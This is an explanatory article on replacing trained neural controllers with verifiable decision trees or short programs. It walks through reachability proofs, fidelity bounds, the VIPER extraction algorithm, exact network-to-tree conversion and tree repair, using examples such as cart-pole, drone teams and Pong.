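# Shipping a verified tree or program in place of a neural controller

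## What is being chosen: the network, its surrogate, or both

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into the next command for a motor, a brake or a rudder. Control engineers have long derived controllers from equations of motion, but many research groups now train neural networks instead. An algorithm adjusts the network in simulation until it performs the task well, usually by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists drones, autonomous vehicles and walking robots among the applications where such networks are common.

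A trained network can control a machine very well even if no one can prove that it is safe. Some teams therefore build a second controller, called the surrogate, which imitates the network but is simple enough to verify. The surrogate is either a decision tree or a short program, and producing it from the network is called extraction. The team must then decide whether to ship the network, the surrogate, or both.

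### The controller and the machine as one loop

The standard teaching example is a pole hinged on top of a cart. *Why CartPole?*, an Imperial College London page for newcomers, describes the system's state with four numbers: the cart's position (up to 2.4 metres either side of the centre), its velocity, the pole's angle (up to 12 degrees either side of vertical) and how fast that angle is changing. The only actions are pushing the cart left or right. Without a controller, the pole soon falls over. A neural policy for this task is a network that repeatedly takes in the four numbers and outputs one of the two pushes.

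Each push changes the four numbers, and the changed numbers are the network's next input. Controller and machine together form a closed loop, which Akinwande and colleagues write, step by step, as

next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

where x is the present state, F(x) the way the machine moves of its own accord, u(x) the network's action, B a matrix that fixes how the action enters the motion, ε a disturbance such as wind, and δ the length of a time step. They call the system safe if it meets two conditions over a fixed number of steps. From every permitted starting state it must reach a goal region, and at no step may it touch a region marked unsafe.

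A proof, unlike a test, covers every permitted starting state. These states form a continuous region, so a million simulated runs still leave almost all of it untested. Studying the network alone isn't enough either, because a guarantee that its output stays within some range for some set of inputs doesn't establish where a thousand consecutive outputs will take the cart.

### Why proofs about networks are hard

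The usual method is reachability analysis, which starts with the set of all initial states, computes the set of states the loop can reach one step later, and repeats. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one family of tools, computing that set exactly is in general intractable when the dynamics are nonlinear and the controller is a network. The tools instead compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state. If this larger set does not overlap the unsafe region, the proof is complete. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the real system may never reach any of the states in the overlap. The overestimate also tends to grow, because each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set.

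A tool can reduce the surplus by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and pass the input through when it is positive. Where a unit could do either, the tool treats the two possibilities separately. Thirty undecided units allow about a billion combinations, and a calculation over 50 time steps includes the network 50 times. Good tools avoid most of these cases, but not reliably, because network verification is NP-hard, as *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) notes. This means that no known algorithm stays fast in the worst case.

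Some neural controllers can be verified. Akinwande and colleagues ran their new tool and five others on 12 test problems from a 2025 competition, after converting the continuous motion to discrete time steps. The stated property holds in eight of the problems, and the new tool proved six of them, two in under a second and the slowest in about 14 minutes. The other two were a quadrotor with 12 state variables over 50 steps and a spacecraft docking task with only four over 40 steps. None of the six tools proved either one; four gave inconclusive results and two could not handle the problem's format.

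All of these proofs cover at most 50 time steps. A property that must hold indefinitely is harder to prove, and Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) found in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* that the leading network verifiers of the time were ineffective for it when the dynamics were complex. A team with a small network and a short horizon should therefore probably try to verify the network directly before it builds anything else. If that works, it can ship the network with its own proof. The rest of the problem concerns teams for whom direct verification fails.

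### What a tree and a program look like

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one measured quantity with a threshold, and the answers lead to a leaf that names the action. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tree that balances the pole with four paths from top to bottom. One tree with those four paths is the following, with leftward angles and speeds counted as negative and with a, b and c standing for numbers that training would fix:

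```
Is the pole's angular velocity below a?  (turning left)
├─ yes:  Is the pole's angle below b?
│        ├─ yes:  push left
│        └─ no:   push right
└─ no:   Is the pole's angle below c?
         ├─ yes:  push left
         └─ no:   push right
```

If b and c were both zero, the first test would make no difference, and the tree would always push the cart toward the side on which the pole leans. If b is slightly above zero and c slightly below, the speed of the pole also matters. A pole swinging left then gets a leftward push shortly before it passes the vertical, which brakes the swing. Vos and Verwer trained their tree directly, without a network to imitate, but a tree extracted from a network has the same form.

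A programmatic controller is a short piece of ordinary code or a formula. Zhu and colleagues extracted one from a network that balances a pendulum by applying a force of any size, to left or right. With η for the angle and ω for the angular velocity, the complete program returns

−12.05·η − 5.87·ω

When the pendulum leans right and is moving right, both terms are negative, so the force pushes it back to the left. The force increases as the pendulum leans further or falls faster.

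A tree that divides the state space into a finite number of regions and takes a single action throughout each is easier to verify than a neural network. As *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) explains, a verification tool can then skip most of the work of bounding a network's internal units over continuous ranges of input. Analyzing the motion of the machine itself remains as difficult as before.

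A controller that is simple enough to verify can still be hard to read. The trees that Farooq and Iqbal extracted for a team of simulated drones have about 1,800 tests each. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, needed 9,757 nodes for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. A readable controller can also perform badly. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) includes an automatically generated cart-pole program that is a few lines long and easy to follow. According to its comments, the program takes no action while the pole is nearly upright, but the next line sets the action to 0, which in this task means a push to the left. The program scored 9.9 points out of 500 on average. A later version, which weighs a correction for the pole against a correction for the cart, scored 500.

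### Verification and certification

Verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every case within stated assumptions. Certification is an authority's acceptance that a product meets the applicable rules. Research papers often blur the two. Akinwande and colleagues write that a tool "certifies" a problem when it has finished a proof, and Farooq and Iqbal call their method a bridge toward "formal certification" without saying who would grant it. Readers who see "certified" in a paper or sales document should check which meaning applies.

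The difference matters because a proof is only one piece of evidence in a certification case, and it can leave a lot uncovered. For example, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with a single test for a version of cart-pole in which the cart must also travel to the right. An automatic solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole never leans beyond a set limit, but the proof covers only the first ten time steps, starts from a small region around the upright position, and replaces the cart's true motion with a linear approximation. Bastani and colleagues openly state these limits, which are reasonable for a demonstration of method.

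An assessor would still have to ask why ten steps are enough, how far a real cart departs from the linear model, what happens when sensors are faulty, and whether the compiled code in the product does the same thing as the tree inside the solver. A longer proof could answer some of these questions, but others call for tests or records of how the team worked.

### Three ways to deploy

One option is to **ship the surrogate and discard the network**, as Bastani and colleagues propose. The network is used to train the tree during development, and only the tree runs in the product. The proof then applies to the program that ships, with no second controller to account for, but the product loses any skill the tree failed to copy.

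One option is to **ship the network with a monitor and a verified fallback**. Zhu and colleagues do this with their pendulum program, which takes over from the network when the network's next action would move the pendulum out of a region known to be safe. The product keeps most of the network's performance, but it is a larger system, and the monitor, the fallback, the switch between controllers and the monitor's model of the machine all have to work.

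**Shipping the network alone and citing the surrogate's proof** keeps the network's full performance and requires nothing extra to run beside it. But the safety claim then rests on a program that is not in the product. The network may act differently from the surrogate in the states that matter for safety, so the claim fails without a further argument.

Few researchers recommend that last arrangement outright, but some come close. Farooq and Iqbal verified their drones' trees and then argued that the results carry over to the original networks. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 per cent of held-out states, a measure known as fidelity. Farooq and Iqbal also derived a bound on how much worse the networks could be than the trees, but they call it vacuous at realistic values. The support for the transfer therefore comes from simulation. Across 10,000 simulated episodes,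 the safety figures they compared differed between trees and networks by no more than 0.6 percentage points. This is useful test evidence about the networks, but only the trees have been verified. Farooq and Iqbal advise adding a run-time monitor before deployment.

For some networks, a proof about the tree also holds for the network, because the network can be converted into a tree that chooses the same action for every possible input. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) do this in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, and propose verifying the tree but running the network. Each test in such a tree may combine several measured quantities, so it is less readable than the cart-pole tree above. Verifying the tree instead of the network was up to 21 times faster on one small benchmark, but only twice as fast on cart-pole.

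Anyone who has to choose among these deployments, or to judge another team's choice, can work through four questions:

1. What exactly did the team prove, and under which assumptions?
2. Which program is the proof about, and is that the program that runs in the product?
3. How much performance did the team give up to get the proof?
4. Which rules apply to the product, and what do they ask of the software that runs in it?

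The order of these questions matters because a good answer to the third does not help a team that has proved the wrong property, or the right property of the wrong program. An assessor working through the fourth will also return to the first two.

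## Why the proof covers only the program that was verified

A closed-loop safety proof is about one machine driven by one particular controller. The theorem has this form:

For every start state x₀ in a set X₀, and every sequence of disturbances w₀, w₁, w₂, … from a set W, the rule

x(t+1) = f(x(t), T(x(t)), w(t))

produces only states outside the unsafe set U, at every step t up to a horizon H.

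In the update rule, f describes how the machine moves and T is the controller, so T helps determine which states occur. If a team replaces T with a network N, the rule produces different states and the theorem no longer applies. N may still be safe, but nobody has proved it.

Zhu and colleagues write C[P] for the program P running in the environment C, and they call P safe only if they can verify C[P]. The proof therefore depends on the environment just as much as on the program. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a tree never loses a toy version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle must keep a bouncing ball off the floor. Their solver found a starting state from which the tree loses, and they fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. The theorem holds only with the longer paddle, even though the tree is the same. Replacing the controller changes the combined system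 at least as much as lengthening the paddle does, so a proof about one controller does not cover its replacement.

A team that ships the tree can argue that it is safe even if it doesn't resemble the network. If the tree agrees with the network on only 60 per cent of states, the product may perform badly, but a sound proof about the tree still holds. The tree's fidelity to the network matters to the safety argument only when the team wants to run the network and cite the tree's proof.

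### A small disagreement that ends at the wall

A made-up machine with a single number for its state shows how that can go wrong. The position x on a line changes by −1 or +1 at every step, as the controller chooses, and there is a wall at 10. Each run starts somewhere between 0 and 5, and there are no disturbances. The tree has one test:

```
Is x at least 5?
├─ yes:  move −1
└─ no:   move +1
```

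The proof has two cases. From a position in [0, 5), meaning from 0 up to but not including 5, the tree moves to a position in [1, 6). From a position in [5, 6), it moves to one in [4, 5). Both results lie within [0, 6), so a run that starts in [0, 5] stays in [0, 6) forever. The set [0, 6), which ends four units short of the wall, is an invariant set, meaning a set that a given controller never leaves once inside.

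Now suppose a network chooses the same action as the tree everywhere in [0, 6) except on [5, 5.06), where it moves +1. That exception makes up 1 per cent of the interval by length, so someone who compared the two controllers evenly across [0, 6) would report 99 per cent fidelity. From 6 upward the network also moves +1, where the tree would move −1. Nobody has compared them there, because the tree never goes there. The two runs from a start at 2.03 are:

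```
tree:     2.03  3.03  4.03  5.03  4.03  5.03  4.03 ...
network:  2.03  3.03  4.03  5.03  6.03  7.03  8.03  9.03  10.03  (wall)
```

The same thing happens from every start less than 0.06 above a whole number. If the starts are spread uniformly over [0, 5], about 6 per cent of runs hit the wall, all within ten steps, even though the theorem about the tree remains true.

The disagreement at 5.03 is harmless in itself, since the wall is still almost five units away and a move of −1 at the next step would bring the machine back. The machine crashes because the network has entered a region where no one checked its behaviour, and there it keeps moving the machine toward the wall. A low disagreement rate on the states the tree visits therefore doesn't measure how the network behaves outside them.

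If the network had agreed with the tree on every state in [0, 6), the proof would have carried over, because the two controllers would have produced identical runs. The network's behaviour beyond 6 would not have mattered. A team would still have to prove that agreement, but the proof would concern single decisions rather than long sequences of them. Partial agreement can also be enough if a run-time monitor blocks every action that would take the machine out of [0, 6), but the product is then the network with a monitor.

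### What a disagreement rate can guarantee

A team that knows how often the two controllers disagree can derive a limit on how often the network fails. The argument starts by running both controllers from the same state with the same disturbances. As long as they choose the same actions, the two runs are identical. If the network's run becomes unsafe within H steps, then either the tree's run also became unsafe or the controllers disagreed somewhere along the way. The probability of at least one disagreement is at most the sum of the probabilities of disagreement at each step, and that sum is H times the average rate, e. So

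P(network fails within H steps) ≤ P(tree fails within H steps) + H·e

If the tree has a proof that covers every start and every disturbance, the first term on the right is zero.

The bound holds only if the team measures e on runs in which either the tree or the network drives the machine itself, over the full horizon, with the starting states and disturbances that the product will meet. Either controller's runs will do because the derivation compares the two runs only up to their first disagreement, and they are identical until then. A rate measured on an even grid of states or on runs with different starting states doesn't qualify.

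In the line example, over ten steps from uniform starts, the tree makes 38 per cent of its decisions in [5, 6), and 6 per cent of those fall on the stretch where the network differs. The correct e is therefore about 2.3 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent measured by length. This gives an upper bound of 23 per cent on the failure rate, which is actually 6 per cent. If the machine always starts at 2.03, the network hits the wall every time, after eight steps. The rate by length is still 1 per cent, which would give a failure probability of at most 8 per cent. Measured on the tree's own run, e is three in eight and the bound is 3, which is consistent with certain failure.

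A bound of 3 is correct but useless, since no probability exceeds 1. Realistic numbers also give bounds above 1. Farooq and Iqbal measured a disagreement rate of e = 0.021 for their drones, so a horizon of just 50 steps gives H·e = 1.05, which is compatible with a network that fails in every run. They state the same bound for their own horizon of 200 steps, where it equals 4.2.

The rate would have to be far lower for the bound to be useful. Farooq and Iqbal computed a collision probability of 0.3 per cent for the trees and set a limit of 1 per cent. That leaves 0.7 percentage points for disagreements over 200 steps, which allows about one disagreement in 29,000 decisions. They measured fidelity on 20,000 held-out decisions. Even if tree and network had agreed on all of them, and the decisions had been statistically independent, they could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence only that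 e was below about 0.015 per cent, which still adds 3 percentage points to the bound. Their figure is also a rate per drone. A disagreement on any drone in a team of five can lead to a collision, so the rate in the bound could be up to five times as high.

The bound is loose because it counts every disagreement as a failure, when most disagreements probably do no harm. But the disagreement rate alone doesn't show which ones are dangerous. Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which two very simple controllers imitate a good one, and the one with higher fidelity performs worse. It always moves left and earns no reward, though it differs from the good controller in only a tiny share of the states it visits, while the other always moves right, differs in a large share, and earns almost the maximum reward.

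### What simulation adds in the drone study

Farooq and Iqbal give a careful version of an argument from simulation that other teams are likely to make.

In their main experiment, five simulated drones move on a grid of 20 by 20 cells and try to capture three stationary targets within 200 steps. At each step, a drone can stay still or move one cell in any of four directions. It can sense targets up to two cells away and exchange messages with drones up to eight cells away, using 128 symbols whose meanings developed during training. Farooq and Iqbal trained a tree to imitate each drone's network on 100,000 recorded decisions. The 97.9 per cent fidelity depended on 50 hand-designed input features, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees that used only the drones' raw observations reached 78.2 per cent.

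They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a tool that computes the probabilities of events in systems with finitely many states. They checked 18 properties, each requiring a probability to meet a threshold, and 16 passed. The 16 included all five safety properties, which covered collisions, boundary violations, minimum separation, deadlock and staying in radio contact. The two failures concerned performance. The drones captured all three targets with a probability of 43.8 per cent, against a required 50, and divided up roles less often than required.

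Even for the trees, these results depend on assumptions. For collisions, the model takes the drones in pairs and replaces the rest of the team with statistical stand-ins estimated from 1,000 recorded runs. It never contains five complete trees acting together. It also makes each tree sometimes act at random, to reflect leaves where the network made mixed choices in a held-out set of decisions. Farooq and Iqbal describe the result as a probabilistic abstraction and don't claim that its errors are always conservative.

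Their comparison with the networks, over 10,000 simulated episodes, covers six of the properties:

| Property | Trees, computed from the model | Networks, simulated | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% | ±0.09 |
| A drone violates the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | ±0.26 |
| Drones keep their minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% | ±0.29 |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | ±0.25 |
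| All three targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | ±0.68 |

The networks did slightly better than the trees on safety in every row. Farooq and Iqbal write that the differences lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but all six differences are larger than the margins they report, the first only barely. So the model and the networks do differ, though only slightly and in the networks' favour. The comparison leaves out deadlock and radio contact.

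This is good statistical evidence about how often the networks fail under the simulated conditions. It isn't a proof, because almost all possible starts remain untested. Five drones can occupy the grid in about ten trillion ways, and the simulation drew 10,000 of them at random. A network could collide every time from some rare arrangement without changing the figures in the table. If the faulty stretch in the line example were 0.00001 wide instead of 0.06, one start in 100,000 would lead to the wall, and a set of 10,000 random runs would miss it about nine times out of ten.

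The figures also depend on where the drones start. Farooq and Iqbal placed them uniformly at random and warn that clustered or adversarial starts could give different results. A fleet that takes off from a single pad would always start clustered.

High average scores have hidden bad behaviour in simpler systems than this one. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard examined controllers for simple benchmark tasks and found that a typical controller with a high average score still has many runs that persistently score badly. Simpler controllers had more such runs. This is a reason not to trust an extracted tree on its average score either, and why the tree needs its proof.

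Farooq and Iqbal offer another argument for the transfer. Although 68 per cent of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred in crowded areas, with at least three other drones in radio range, only 7 per cent occurred when another drone was within two cells. A disagreement is therefore less likely to cause an immediate collision. But it can still cause one several steps later, as the disagreement at 5.03 led to the wall, and counting the disagreements near other drones doesn't rule that out.

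It is also unclear how much the trees contribute to the safety case for the networks. The 0.2 per cent reported for the networks comes from simulating them for 10,000 episodes, which a team could have done without extracting a tree. Simulation is a reasonable way to estimate the collision property because the property is a probability. The trees may help engineers understand what the drones are doing, and the model checker can recompute the probabilities for other starting positions without new training.

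Farooq and Iqbal also outline a more cautious version of their method, which would replace the model's estimated probabilities with 99 per cent confidence intervals and have the model checker use the worst value in each. They expect this to raise the collision bound from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent, which would still meet the limit. This would be a stronger claim, but it would still depend on sampled data.

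### Converting the network exactly

The exact conversion by Chang and colleagues avoids all these difficulties, because the tree and the network never disagree and e is zero. They prove that the conversion is exact for networks whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The network must also choose from a finite list of actions by taking the one with the largest output, and the tree must break ties in the same way as the network. The proof therefore doesn't cover a network that outputs a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle.

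Their smallest example shows how the conversion works. A network has one hidden unit, which passes on the input x if x is positive and otherwise gives zero. Its three outputs are 0.001, 0 and the value of the hidden unit. If x is zero or less, the outputs are 0.001, 0 and 0, so the network takes the first action. If x is positive, the third output equals x, and the network takes the third action if x exceeds 0.001 and the first action otherwise. The equivalent tree therefore needs two tests:

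```
Is x at most 0?
├─ yes:  action 1
└─ no:   Is x at most 0.001?
         ├─ yes:  action 1
         └─ no:   action 3
```

With more units, the algorithm continues in the same way, splitting on each hidden unit that could be either on or off. Once all the units are settled, it splits on which output is largest. Before each split, it checks whether any input could reach each side, and it leaves out branches that none can reach. The result is called a soft decision tree because each test passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a smooth function before comparing it with a threshold, though the path through the tree is still a definite series of yes-or-no answers.

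The size of the tree limits the method. Chang and colleagues show that the number of nodes grows at most polynomially with the width of the hidden layers, but the exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. With two hidden layers and the four inputs of cart-pole, doubling the width can multiply the bound by 256. For a quadrotor with 12 inputs and the same number of layers, the factor is about 17 million. These are upper limits, and the trees the algorithm builds can be much smaller. The algorithm converted all the test networks in under a minute, but those networks were small. The cart-pole ones had one or two hidden layers of eight units.

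The reductions in verification time were uneven. On mountain car, a task in which a weak engine must get a car up a hill, Chang and colleagues first gave the solver all the time steps at once. It exceeded 60,000 seconds, nearly 17 hours, on horizons longer than 38 steps with the one-unit network, but reached 64 steps with the equivalent tree. On cart-pole it could not get past ten steps with either. The speed-ups of up to 21 times on mountain car and twice on cart-pole come instead from reachability analysis, over 200 steps for mountain car and 25 for cart-pole. Chang and colleagues used their own solver for both trees and networks and left a fuller comparison with leading verification tools to future work. It is therefore uncertain whether a team with such a small network would gain anything by verifying a tree instead of verifying the network directly with a current tool.

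The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the small example, an input very close to 0.001 could fall on different sides of the threshold in the tree and the compiled network. A team that verifies the tree but runs the network needs to show that such differences can't matter.

Some conversions described as exact don't cover every input. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that scales much better because it builds only the branches that the training data reach. Monke and colleagues estimate that it could convert a network with 10,000 hidden units in 3 to 30 minutes, although it might need up to 630 gigabytes of memory. The tree matches the network up to rounding on the branches that are built. For inputs that would take any other branch, it has no output until someone adds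 one. They designed the method to explain networks, and the gaps may be acceptable for that purpose. But the gaps are a serious problem for a safety proof because they lie outside the training data, like the positions beyond 6 in the line example.

A proof about a surrogate can sometimes also apply to the original even if the two differ, provided the verified result holds by a margin larger than a known limit on that difference. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022) takes this approach with a surrogate that approximates a driving system's safety score, but the limit holds only with a stated probability.

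## Building, verifying and compiling the surrogate

A team that ships the tree needs a tree that controls the machine well, a proof that this tree is safe, and evidence that the compiled program behaves the same as the tree in the proof. It doesn't need the earlier arguments about the network. The team works in that order, but when a proof fails, it often has to go back and change the tree.

### Extraction with VIPER

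The simplest way to copy a network is to record its decisions while it controls the machine and fit a tree to the record. But the record contains only states that the network visits. When the tree makes a slightly different choice, the machine drifts into states that are missing from the record, where the tree's action may be little better than a guess. Bastani and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called VIPER, in which the tree controls the machine during training and the network supplies the correct answers:

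1. Run the machine several times and record every state. The network is in control in the first round, and the latest tree in every later round.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would choose there, and add it to the states from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from this collection, picking a state more often if a wrong action there is costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the training set with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm, and return to step 1.
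5. After a fixed number of rounds, test all the trees and keep the best one.

The weight of a state s in step 3 is

V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a

where V(s) is the total reward that the network collects on average from s onward, and Q(s, a) is the total if the first action is a and the network chooses all the later ones. Suppose that a cart-pole controller earns one point per step. With the pole nearly upright, a wrong push might cost half a point on average, because the next push corrects it. With the pole close to its limit, a wrong push might end the run and cost 150 points. VIPER would then pick the second state 300 times as often as the first.

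The weighting makes the trees much smaller, and smaller trees are faster to verify. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 769 nodes to reach the perfect score of 21, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. A score of 20 took 127 nodes with weighting and 3,459 without it.

VIPER doesn't guarantee a good tree. Bastani and colleagues prove a limit on the lost reward for a closely related algorithm, but the proof requires a convex loss function, which trees don't have, and they describe their tree-fitting step as a heuristic. The weights are also based on reward, so if the reward doesn't reflect a hazard, VIPER won't give extra weight to the states where the hazard arises.

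### The proofs for Pong and cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues verified four trees, each for a different property:

| Task | Nodes | Property | Solving time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | Small changes to the input don't change the action | Under 3 s per state | Computed at 5 states |
| Toy Pong | 31 | The paddle never misses the ball | Under 5 s | Counterexample, then a proof after a repair |
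| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | The pole stays within its limit for ten steps | 1.5 s | Proved for a linear approximation |
| Cart-pole, staying in place | 3 | The system settles at its target state | 3.9 s | Proved close to that state |

The Atari result is the weakest of the four. It shows how far the input can vary around a particular state before the tree changes its action, but not that the action is good. Bastani and colleagues chose this property because they had no equations for the game. A verification tool for networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and timed out after an hour on the fifth, although it was checking a separately trained network.

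The toy Pong proof is much stronger because it covers unlimited time. Bastani and colleagues assume that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and that its vertical speed never drops below a minimum. They then show that the ball is travelling upward again within 40 steps. It then bounces off the top and comes back down, so the same argument applies to every later return.

The tree had played perfectly in tests, but when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. This counterexample led Bastani and colleagues to lengthen the paddle. The second repair they found was to add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem region. The original network handled this case correctly, but they point out that it may fail in others that nobody has found.

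In the last task, neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, because a controller can earn full reward by keeping the pole up without ever bringing it to rest. It takes luck for an extracted tree to have a property that the original controller lacks. Bastani and colleagues replaced the network with a conventional controller computed from the equations of motion and extracted a tree from that.

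### Checking the tree leaf by leaf

Because each leaf applies one action, or one formula, throughout its region, a verifier can follow the machine region by region, as the two-case proof for the machine on a line did by hand. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023), automate this for nonlinear systems. One of their examples is a cart-pole tree that they extracted with VIPER and pruned:

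```
Is the pole's angle at most −0.014?
├─ yes:  push left
└─ no:   Is its angular velocity at most −0.201?
         ├─ yes:  push left
         └─ no:   push right
```

Suppose the angle can be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.01 radians and the angular velocity anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1 radians per second. The first test splits this box at an angle of −0.014. In the left piece, the tree pushes left. In the right piece, the angular velocity is always above −0.201, so the tree pushes right. The algorithm computes where each piece can go during the next control period of 0.02 seconds and checks whether it touches the unsafe region. The next round starts from the sets reached at the end of the period.

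Like the network verifiers, the algorithm encloses these sets in slightly larger ones, so a failed proof may be a false alarm. If every new set lies inside sets that the algorithm has already examined, no new states can occur and the proof holds for unlimited time.

Schilling and colleagues proved that the pole never leans more than 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees. The proof doesn't limit how far the cart travels, because the argument that no new states appear succeeded only for the pole's angle and angular velocity. The tree never tests the cart's position, so a product with a track of limited length would need an additional way to keep the cart on it.

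Their largest example is a quadrotor with six state variables, controlled by a tree of 177 nodes. They give the proof time as 84 seconds in one part of the paper and 6.5 minutes in another. An earlier team verified the original network, but had to divide the set of starting states into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes to verify. The two teams used different tools, so the tree may account for only part of the difference in time.

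Schilling and colleagues found that the size of the tree matters less than how often a set of states straddles one of the tree's tests, because the set must then be split and each split adds error. They could not verify a cart-pole controller that starts with the pole hanging down.

### Why no method always works

Schilling and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can verify every tree when the number of steps is unlimited, even if the machine only adds the tree's output to its state at each step. They construct a tree that runs a computer program. Two state variables hold the program's counters, a third holds the number of the current instruction, and each leaf changes the three variables as that instruction requires. The machine reaches its goal exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

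If the number of steps is limited, an algorithm can always find the answer for such simple machines, but the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. One reason for the difficulty is that the number of sets can multiply at each step. If every set reached all the leaves of a four-leaf tree at every step, the algorithm would have to follow 4⁵⁰ (about 10³⁰) sets after 50 steps.

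Most sets reach only one or two leaves, which is why the proofs above took minutes. Decision trees are typically easy to verify, but a team can't know in advance that its own tree will be typical. Verifying a closed loop is undecidable in general for neural networks too, so a tree's advantage is practical and has to be shown by measuring solving times.

### What happens between time steps

Many proofs, including those of Bastani and colleagues, treat time as a series of separate steps. They show that the machine is safe at each step, but it could still leave the safe region and return between steps. Schilling and colleagues illustrate this with a quadrotor path that is inside its corridor at every sampling time but leaves it in between. Their method avoids this by enclosing all the states during each control period.

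A team with a discrete-time tool can add a safety margin instead. If the machine moves at no more than v metres per second and is checked every δ seconds, it can travel at most v·δ/2 metres past a boundary and return by the next check. A drone that flies at up to 3 metres per second and is checked every 0.2 seconds therefore needs a margin of 0.3 metres. This assumes that the discrete model gives the correct position at each check. Many models only approximate it, and the approximation error needs its own margin.

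### Repairing a tree that fails

A tree with excellent test results can still fail verification. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) selected six high-scoring cart-pole controllers, three extracted with VIPER and three trained directly as trees. All six passed verification for ten steps, the horizon that Bastani and colleagues had used. None passed for 200 steps, and one passed for only 27.

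König and colleagues found actual runs that end in failure for two of the VIPER trees, so not all of these failures are false alarms. One of these trees fails from only 12 of 100 million random starts. A test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly miss this, but a fleet that makes 100,000 starts a day would have a failure about every 12 weeks.

VESPA uses failed proofs to improve the tree. The verifier returns the regions from which the machine may become unsafe and traces them back several steps, to a point where a different action could still help. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the tree further, starting half of its practice runs in those regions. The verifier checks the result, and the cycle repeats.

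The results depended on the task. In mountain car with continuously variable engine force, none of the 12 initial trees was safe from every starting position. After up to five rounds, VESPA produced a tree with a complete proof over 200 steps in 53 of 60 attempts. The same loop without the counterexamples succeeded in 46, so repeated training and verification alone accounted for much of the benefit.

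On cart-pole, VESPA raised the average number of verified steps from 64 to at least 93, but no tree was verified for all 200. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 attempts. The average score also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500. The verification result is weaker than the unlimited-time proof by Schilling and colleagues, probably in large part because König and colleagues also required the cart to stay on its track.

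### Ensembles of trees

A single tree may need thousands of tests to imitate a complicated network. An ensemble combines smaller trees, often 5 to 30 of them. Each tree contributes to a score for every action, and the controller takes the action with the highest total.

An ensemble is harder to verify because a single leaf no longer determines the action. The verifier has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree, and 20 trees with 16 leaves each have up to 16²⁰ combinations. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli et al., 2024) handles this with Veritas, a solver designed for ensembles. The method groups states by conditions such as "the robot is next to a wall" and uses Veritas to find which groups the controller can move between. If no chain of moves leads from a start group to an unsafe group, the controller is safe. If one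 does, the tool checks whether the chain corresponds to a real run, and if it doesn't, divides the groups more finely and tries again.

The test problems included block stacking, transport planning, an aircraft-parts warehouse and a small wheeled robot. The ensembles usually matched their neural teachers closely, except in the warehouse problem, and verifying them was often orders of magnitude faster. In several cases the tool verified the ensemble, sometimes within seconds, but had not finished verifying the network after 12 hours.

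One of the robot's networks was unsafe, but the ensembles that imitated it were safe. They turned in the last step before the wall, while the network drove on. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training encouraged it. A different training run could just as well have produced an unsafe imitation of a safe network, so the ensemble needs its own proof.

### Doing without the network

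A team that plans to ship a tree may not need a network. VESPA worked from trees trained directly with reinforcement learning, and two other approaches replace the learning altogether.

*In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) searches through all trees up to a given size. Its algorithm takes a simulator, a list of start states and a list of allowed thresholds, and returns the tree that performs best. It can skip many trees that would behave the same as one it has already tried. For example, if raising a threshold from 1 to 2 doesn't change the test's outcome for any state in a recorded run, the new tree would produce exactly the same run. For cart-pole with 100 start states and trees of depth two, this reduced the search from 2.2 million trees to 88,000, and the time from about 7.5 seconds to 1.3.

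The number of possible trees still grows exponentially with the number of tests each contains. With p possible tests, k actions and n tests in the tree, there are up to pⁿ·kⁿ⁺¹ trees, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ for p = 80, k = 2 and n = 7. For mountain car with trees of depth three, going from 5 to 20 thresholds per variable increased the average search time from 6 seconds to over 7 minutes. The guarantee of Demirović and colleagues covers only the listed start states, so a team that needs safety from a continuous range of starts still has to verify the tree that the search returns.

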